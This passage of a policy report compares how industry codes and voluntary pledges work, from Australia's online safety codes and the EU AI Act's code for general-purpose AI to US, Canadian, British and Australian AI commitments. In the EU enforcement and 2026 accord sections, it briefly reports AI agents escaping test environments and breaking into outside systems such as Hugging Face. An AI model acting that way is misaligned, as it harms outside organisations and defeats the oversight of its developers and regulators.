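The industry body Communications Alliance (2023) welcomed the registration of the first five codes, but in January 2024 it objected to the draft standards, partly because of their complexity. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia warned in *What are the RES and DIS codes and why do they matter* that the standards would make companies scan private emails, photos and files.

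The regulator's defence of hash matching is fairly strong, since a match requires a file that experts have already verified. The Commissioner also argued that each time an abuse image circulates, it violates the child's privacy again. But the standard also requires services to disrupt new abuse material, for which no hash exists. In 2023 eSafety acknowledged that companies had often not yet tested or deployed automated tools for this effectively at scale. An unreliable tool could flag innocent family photographs, so the privacy objection is stronger here. The exceptions for encryption and feasibility reduce this risk but do not remove it.

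Scarlet Alliance, which represents sex workers, and other groups objected to the age-restriction codes. Scarlet Alliance's *Submission to the Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2024) warned that the codes could restrict sex education and information on reducing the harm from drugs. The concern is reasonable, because the restricted category includes high-impact material on themes such as suicide, drug dependency and racism. In defence of the codes, eSafety cited research finding that 26% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online. That is a good reason to restrict pornography, but it does not address the concern about educational material.

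The consumer group ACCAN complained that the public had too little time to comment on the first codes. The associations that ran the consultation represented the companies that would have to follow the codes.

### Whether the power improved the drafts

The Commissioner's power to replace the codes improved most of the drafts. In February 2023 she considered all eight inadequate, and after revisions she registered six. For example, Inman Grant (2023), in *Statement of Preliminary Views*, faulted the social media draft on three matters, and she registered the revised version four months later. The code for websites and storage, which she refused, also improved. It fell short on five matters in February but on three in May, when she no longer objected to its provisions on reporting and on cooperation between companies. She was judging the results of her own demands, but those she made in February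 were specific and public, so outsiders can check the later texts against them.

The threat of a standard did not persuade the associations to accept scanning, the requirement they resisted most. They lost little by refusing, because the standard required roughly what the regulator had wanted in the code, and in places less, and it started a year later. Its main added burden was that companies could be fined without first receiving a direction. As in the economists' models, the threat was weak because the fallback came late and was little more burdensome than the deal.

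An association also has to find a text that its reluctant members will accept, which probably made agreement on scanning harder. The regulator did not need their consent, so its power to replace the codes was useful even though the threat of using it had not worked.

In the second round, the Commissioner again asked for stronger commitments, and this time the associations strengthened them enough for her to register every code. Her two earlier refusals may have made her threat more credible. But Parliament had also passed a law in November 2024 that required social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Those platforms had to start checking ages by December 2025 anyway, so the codes added fewer new requirements for them.

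## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) first set out its duties for AI developers in the AI Act, a law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The code of practice for general-purpose AI came later to explain those duties, and following it is one way for a developer to show that it meets them. The code itself never becomes binding, unlike Australia's online safety codes, which become binding when the regulator registers them.

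The law had already passed, so companies could not prevent it by volunteering. The case is better evidence of how a deadline and a fallback rule affect the writing of a code, and of what companies do while a law binds them but nobody can yet enforce it.

### Binding duties and a voluntary way to meet them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 53 of the Act, companies that put such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with a biological attack or acting outside human control. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that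 a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Act leaves most of the detail to the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer, and the safety and security chapter is only for the few that make the most advanced models. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code is presented as guidance that creates no new obligations.

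In July 2025 the European Commission promised that companies that signed the code would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that proved compliance in other ways. The incentive is easier treatment under an existing law, similar to the lighter inspections that Innes and Sam found among members of America's 33/50 programme.

Signing the code gives a company only a limited legal advantage. Signatories do not get the "presumption of conformity" that companies get for meeting an official European technical standard. This presumption means that regulators assume a company complies unless they can show otherwise.

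### What Article 56 says

Article 56 governs the code. As passed in 2024, it worked like this, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, and by the law firm Mishcon de Reya:

1. The code had to be ready by 2 May 2025.
2. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result.
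3. The Commission *may* approve the code and give it "a general validity within the Union".
4. If nobody can finish a code by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission *may* write common rules instead.

The fourth step, in paragraph 9, is the fallback rule, which is triggered partly by a date. If there had been no code by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules or done nothing. Companies would have had the same duties either way, but without common rules they would have had no agreed way to show that they met them.

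The AI Office also assessed a code whose drafting it had organised. If it had found the code inadequate, the Commission would have had to write the rules itself or explain why it hadn't, so the office's officials had little reason to be strict.

The third step, in which the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity", was the closest thing in Article 56 to a conversion clause. The Act did not define "general validity", and approval would probably not have obliged companies that had not signed the code to follow it. The Commission seems never to have used the power, and the EU abolished it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The omnibus explains that codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

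Paragraph 9 remains in place after the change, but lawyers could disagree about how much of it still applies. The condition about an unfinished code expired once a code existed. The condition about an inadequate code has no obvious expiry date, and the omnibus requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether the code achieves its aims. If the code falls behind the technology, the Commission could arguably find it inadequate and write common rules. It is not obliged to do so, and British ministers have left a similar power over connected devices unused since 2022.

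The EU has used the same design for its rules on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code for these rules by August 2026, and the Commission may write common rules if it finds that code inadequate. Unlike the provision for general-purpose AI, this one sets no date.

### Why a late code was enough

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Drafters miss the deadline for the code |
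| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code, after three drafts |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the Board judge it adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties start to apply, and the fallback date passes |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can start enforcing the duties |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement extends to models that were on the market before August 2025 |

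The drafters missed the May deadline by ten weeks, but the Act attached no consequence to missing it. They finished three weeks before the August fallback date, which did carry a consequence, and the Commission confirmed that the code was adequate the day before that date. This timing suggests that the fallback date mattered more than the official deadline, although companies wanted guidance by August anyway because their duties began the same day.

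The fallback gave companies a reason to let a code be written, but no reason to sign it. Common rules written by the Commission would have bound every developer. An adequate code removed that risk for all of them, however few signed, because Article 56 doesn't require a minimum number of signatures. Free-riding was therefore even easier than among Norwegian companies or German bottlers, where too little cooperation would have triggered the binding rule.

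### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories. Every company that Euronews named is still on it, so the ones that left were probably small.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission says xAI must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. xAI's choice is odd if companies decide what to sign mainly by the burden of compliance, since the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three.

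Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its complaint had some support in the industry. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as saying the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the list of signatories.

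Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission told them to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that in practice the AI Office assumes developers have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters "another way".

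The code is voluntary, but its content is becoming the standard for all companies. A company that chooses its own way to comply with the Act has to persuade officials who already have a checklist. It might succeed, and a court might eventually decide that the code asks for more than the Act does, a point that signatories have in practice agreed not to argue. But few companies will want to risk a fine by trying.

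### Outside testing, from draft to final code

Did writing the code under a deadline raise or lower its baseline? One commitment, on testing by outsiders, gives a rough answer.

| Text | What it asks for before release |
|---|---|
| Third draft of the code, March 2025 | Independent outsiders assess the model's systemic risks, including by testing the model |
| Final code, July 2025 | Independent outsiders test the model |
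| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Outsiders test the model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testing is feasible |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, mid-2025 | Anthropic seeks advice from outside experts when it assesses the model |

The final text is narrower than the third draft. It requires outside testing of the model but no independent review of the company's overall judgement about risk. A developer can also skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it started looking early for qualified testers and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

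On outside evaluation, the code asks for more than leading companies had promised in their own policies, but less than its drafters had proposed four months earlier. It makes outside testing the default and requires developers to give a reason for skipping it, while OpenAI's framework left the decision to OpenAI. The code also requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after release.

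The deadline may not explain the retreat. Companies could refuse to sign, and a code rejected by OpenAI and Google would have been of little use to the Commission whatever the deadline. The drafters may also have retreated because few organisations are qualified to test frontier models. The evidence comes from only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, which is a small sample.

Much of the code is also worded loosely enough that its strictness depends on how officials interpret it. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Signatories have to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report turns this requirement into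 a detailed checklist and a list of priorities. The Commission can therefore tighten or relax the baseline without changing the code's text, but companies have grounds to complain if guidance adds duties they never accepted.

A more basic weakness is that companies still make the central judgements. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers' own criteria partly determine what counts as compliance, and even what counts as "frontier". Developers decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of these choices that would not dictate what they should be. The list would make it easier to compare developers, though a company with low standards could describe them accurately and still comply.

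### A year of duties without enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI applied but the Commission could not enforce them, so companies had a reason to delay complying.

The duty to publish a summary of training material is the best one to check, since anyone can see whether a company has done so. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had provided only sketchy information, or none. That month the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form on training data or had ignored informal questions.

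Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the recipients had not. This is weak evidence that signatories behaved better, because some of them may be among the recipients, and because nobody has published the number of companies that the duty covers, so it's impossible to calculate a compliance rate.

The grace period was also meant to be gentle. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, calls supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative". Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that OpenAI had published an account of how its practices match the code, just before enforcement was due to begin. OpenAI had signed the code a year earlier, so the enforcement date affected at least the timing of this account, whether or not it changed OpenAI's practices.

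### The AI Office starts work

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The fixed sum is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Detailed rules followed on 10 August, covering how the Commission tests models and runs cases that could end in a fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

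The Commission sent its first requests for information three weeks after its powers began. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions on safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Not every developer got a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one.

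That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

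OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code, but the incidents still occurred. The companies also faced a formal investigation, though the incidents alone would have justified one.

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports lawyers as saying that it doesn't, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, the most dangerous period is covered by the voluntary code but not by the binding Act, and the Commission could do little to a signatory that ignored that part of its promise.

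The opposite argument is that the duty to manage a model's risks is meaningless if it begins only at release, since the model may already have done damage by then. A court may have to choose between these readings, or the EU could settle the matter by amending the Act, as it did with other parts in 2026.

The office also has limited means of gathering information. Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

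Individual promises can still become binding. If the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission may make them legally binding under Article 93. The omnibus gave the AI Office a similar power over AI products that a company builds on its own model, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company breaks its commitment. The regulator doesn't need an industry-wide agreement or a new law to use these powers, but it can use them only on one company at a time and only after something has gone wrong.

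### High-risk rules that waited for standards

The AI Act has a second set of rules, for "high-risk" uses of AI. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, were due to start a year later.

These duties are also law, but companies planned to meet them by following technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A company that meets an official standard gets a presumption of conformity, which the code does not provide. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate accuracy mean, and cannot be sure an inspector will agree.

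On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules begin once it decided that standards or other adequate guidance were available. Systems in the first group would then have six months to comply, and those in the second group twelve. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

The trigger was discretionary, but the rules would have started automatically on a fixed date if the Commission had not used it. If the Commission had declared the standards ready in December 2026, the rules on hiring and credit would have started in June 2027, six months before that date. As with Germany's bottle deposit, the countdown would have begun only when officials announced their finding.

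The proposal was attractive because companies would not have to prepare before they knew what the standards required. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had already called for a two-year pause.

The proposal would also have rewarded delay. Many of the experts who write the standards come from companies that would have gained from each month the committees took, up to the latest dates. A single expert can't stall a committee for long, and some companies want a standard early so that they can sell compliant products. But the only people in the process who would have lost anything from a delay were those the rules protect, such as job applicants, and they have few seats on the committees. The latest dates limited the damage and made the proposal much safer than a trigger with no end date.

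### Fixed dates, and what the delay gave away

Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and fixed the start dates at the latest ones allowed. The rules for the first group now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to 高, by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025. Enforcing the rules on time would have been difficult in the other 19 even if the standards had been ready.

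The Commission was partly to blame for the late standards. The Act allows it to write "common specifications" itself when standards don't arrive, but this is another optional fallback. The omnibus lists these specifications among the things that were delayed.

In theory, fixed dates remove the incentive to stall, because a slow committee can no longer postpone the rules. Companies also know when to be ready. But the rules can't start sooner, even if the standards are finished early. More than 100 civil society groups had opposed the wider package of digital reforms as a retreat on fundamental rights, and they still saw the fixed dates as a long delay.

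The delay has a lasting effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Units of the same type and model sold later are also exempt. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt products, and a reason to launch them before the rules begin and avoid improving them much afterwards. Software usually changes often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly, depending on how strictly regulators define a significant change.

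Companies that waited, expecting a postponement, also fared better than those that had prepared for August 2026, because they saved more than a year of compliance costs. Negotiators missed an expected agreement in late April because they disagreed about the rules for products, according to Mondaq. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the old starting date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until weeks before the deadline, companies could not be sure whether it would apply.

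Under the omnibus, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but there is no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards and guidance are late again, the rules will still start in December 2027 unless the EU passes another postponement. Companies deciding how much to spend in 2027 know that the EU has already postponed the rules once.

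## AI pledges made while a law was promised: the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia

The EU passed its AI law first and then organised a code to explain it. In 2023 and 2024, the governments of the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia instead accepted voluntary promises from AI developers and announced that binding rules would follow, but they set no date or event that would bring those rules into force. Canada's bill died, Australia dropped its plan, and a new American president revoked the few federal rules that existed. In Britain, AI companies were still signing pledges in December 2026.

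### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, were to:

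- test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outside experts;
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-made sound and images;
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests;
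- do research on risks to society, such as discrimination;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended these promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This event-based sunset clause ends the promises when a law takes effect, but does nothing to bring that law about. If Congress never acts, the promises have no end date, which is better for the public than a pledge that lapses. But the companies also have no deadline to prepare for.

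The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. The EU's AI Act has covered testing, security and reporting since August 2025, and California and New York now have their own laws. A company that wanted to drop its promises could argue that one of these laws had replaced them. The argument is weak, because the White House presumably meant federal rules, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

The scope is also unclear. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that means the frontier of July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every large model the leading companies have released since. If the frontier moves, they cover only models more powerful than every rival at release, and the second-best developer would have no obligations under them. In September 2023 the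 White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which removed the problem for the companies that signed that version.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, but it did not attach a bill. President Obama had also published his privacy principles in 2012 without a bill.

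### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues tested whether the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff have access. The team then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

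| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its low score is partly a matter of time.

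Companies did best on promises that took little effort or helped sell the product. All 16 published their models' capabilities. All 16 also met the indicator on joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government non-public information about their models. The average score for marking AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no such models, and most of those passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

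Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven had published no evidence on any of the three indicators, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The 17% figure must be right, because the scores they report for individual companies can't average 22.9%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which is more surprising because companies have to publicise such rewards to attract reports.

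A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information only about their models' capabilities, limits and tests, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero. Publishing details of its security could help a thief. Other scores are too generous, because many of the promises are vague and the team gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

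The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, because there is no measurement from before July 2023. A company that already tested its models got the same credit as one that started testing because of the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Economists had the same difficulty evaluating America's 33/50 programme.

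### The federal rules that came and went

President Biden made part of the commitments binding. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

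President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule. As Wang and colleagues note, the revocation did not cancel the voluntary commitments. It did end the only federal rules that went with them. An executive order lets a president turn a pledge into a duty without waiting for Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

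The commitments may still influence a later law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists them among the existing "building blocks" for national rules on frontier AI. A law that copied them would bind companies that never signed, but it would be just as vague, and a court could hardly enforce a duty to "prioritize research" on social risks.

### Secret reviews and export controls in June 2026

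Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

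The White House has not made the terms of the review public. It went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

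Economists would expect a threat like this to work better than a promise of legislation, because the government already had the power, had just shown it would use it, and could act in days. Three weeks off the market is a serious loss for a company about to release a model. OpenAI's decision to limit a release on request fits this expectation, although the company may have had other reasons to be careful.

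But the arrangement has serious faults as a way of making safety rules binding. Small developers can't prepare for a review whose terms they don't know, and outsiders can't judge whether the terms are strict, whether officials apply them evenly, or whether companies comply. Officials can relax the terms without anyone noticing. And because export controls exist to protect national security, the government may ignore dangers that matter mainly to ordinary users.

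### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It came after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems and after several company leaders called for slower development. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

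The accord is one page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of its wording, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company must have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release. They also have to keep models from hacking into other systems.
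2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as agreeing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also agree to carry out the steps whether or not a law requires it. They do not promise to propose a law, and they set no date or event that would lead to one. This is weaker than Biden's statement, which promised that the administration would seek legislation.

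| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts test the models | An outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the company's controls work |
| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | Not among the four layers |
| End date | When similar regulations take effect | None |
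| Future law | The White House will pursue one | A law "may make sense" |

The 2026 accord is stronger on oversight inside the company. Its third layer goes further than the EU's code of practice, which requires outside tests only of the model. Meta refused to sign the EU code but signed this accord, perhaps because the accord lets each company decide what an adequate control is. The accord's four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, but it provides neither the published standards nor the public regulator that financial auditors work under.

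Supporters see the accord as a sensible way to make companies responsible without halting AI development. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

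Some signatories described it more modestly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only regulation, legal liability and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

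Pascal's criticism is hard to answer, because the threat of a law was so weak when the companies signed. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap until federal legislation, which the president still opposes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had already made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and doubted that outsiders could inspect such complex models, as its third layer requires.

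Existing law could still give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks a public promise. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Private lawsuits may matter more. OpenAI faces a class action over its agent's attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that skipped an audit it had publicly promised would have a harder time persuading a jury that it had been careful.

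### Canada's code and the bill that died

Canada made the most concrete promise, because its bill was already before Parliament. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government did not expect to apply before 2025.

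ChatGPT came out five months after the bill, and ministers decided not to wait for the law. In September 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The government presented it as measures to apply before regulation under the Act. The code covers accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus were among the first to sign. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, refused, saying that Canada needed more builders and not more referees.

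Meanwhile the bill stalled in committee. Critics complained that the government had consulted too few people and left too much to later regulations, and in November 2023 Champagne proposed long amendments that would have covered general-purpose AI. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general suspended Parliament at his request, which ended the bill. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that May, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

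There is little sign that the code delayed the bill. The bill had already been moving slowly for 15 months when the code was introduced, and it died because the government was collapsing. The companies that had signed the code were then preparing for a law that no longer had a draft text.

### Britain's promise and the Seoul commitments

In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government stated that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks well enough, but gave no test for when that would be. Labour's manifesto that June was firmer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech in July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim, but the government's list of planned bills included none on AI.

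At a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected legislation within a year that would make the voluntary agreements legally binding.

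The bill didn't appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they now wanted a broader bill in a later session of Parliament. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for developing AI in a human-centred way, in December 2026. The principles came out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland two months earlier, and were drafted by a charitable foundation rather than a ministry. Nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech, the newest promises were still voluntary, like those made at Bletchley Park, though a bill could still make developers' duties binding.

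Britain also led the one international pledge that had a deadline, together with South Korea. Under the text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories and dates that summit to February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of which had signed at Seoul. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the eight signatories not on the list. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft for future models, and then missed its own three-month deadline for a final version. Signatories could also change their approach if they explained why.

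A compliance rate of 60% is not bad for a promise with no penalty. Several companies published in the last weeks before the summit, which suggests that the date mattered. Nobody had said what would happen to the 40% that did not comply. At the summit, speakers stressed the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion article, argued afterwards that governments should have set a deadline for binding international laws and capability levels that would trigger audits.

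### Australia's two sets of guardrails

On 5 September 2024 Australia published both a voluntary AI safety standard and a proposal to make nearly the same rules compulsory. Each contained ten "guardrails", on matters such as testing, human oversight, record-keeping and telling people when they are dealing with AI. The first nine were almost identical. The tenth voluntary guardrail was for companies to consult the people their systems affect, while the tenth compulsory one would have required an assessment showing that the company met the other nine.

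The compulsory version would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to the most capable general-purpose models. The government consulted on whether to enact it through existing laws, a framework law or a single AI act, but set no date. It wanted to let companies start early on rules they would have to follow later, which is sensible if the law comes. A survey published with the standard found that 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI responsibly, but only 29% were following the relevant practices. That gap was a reason to expect little from a purely voluntary standard.

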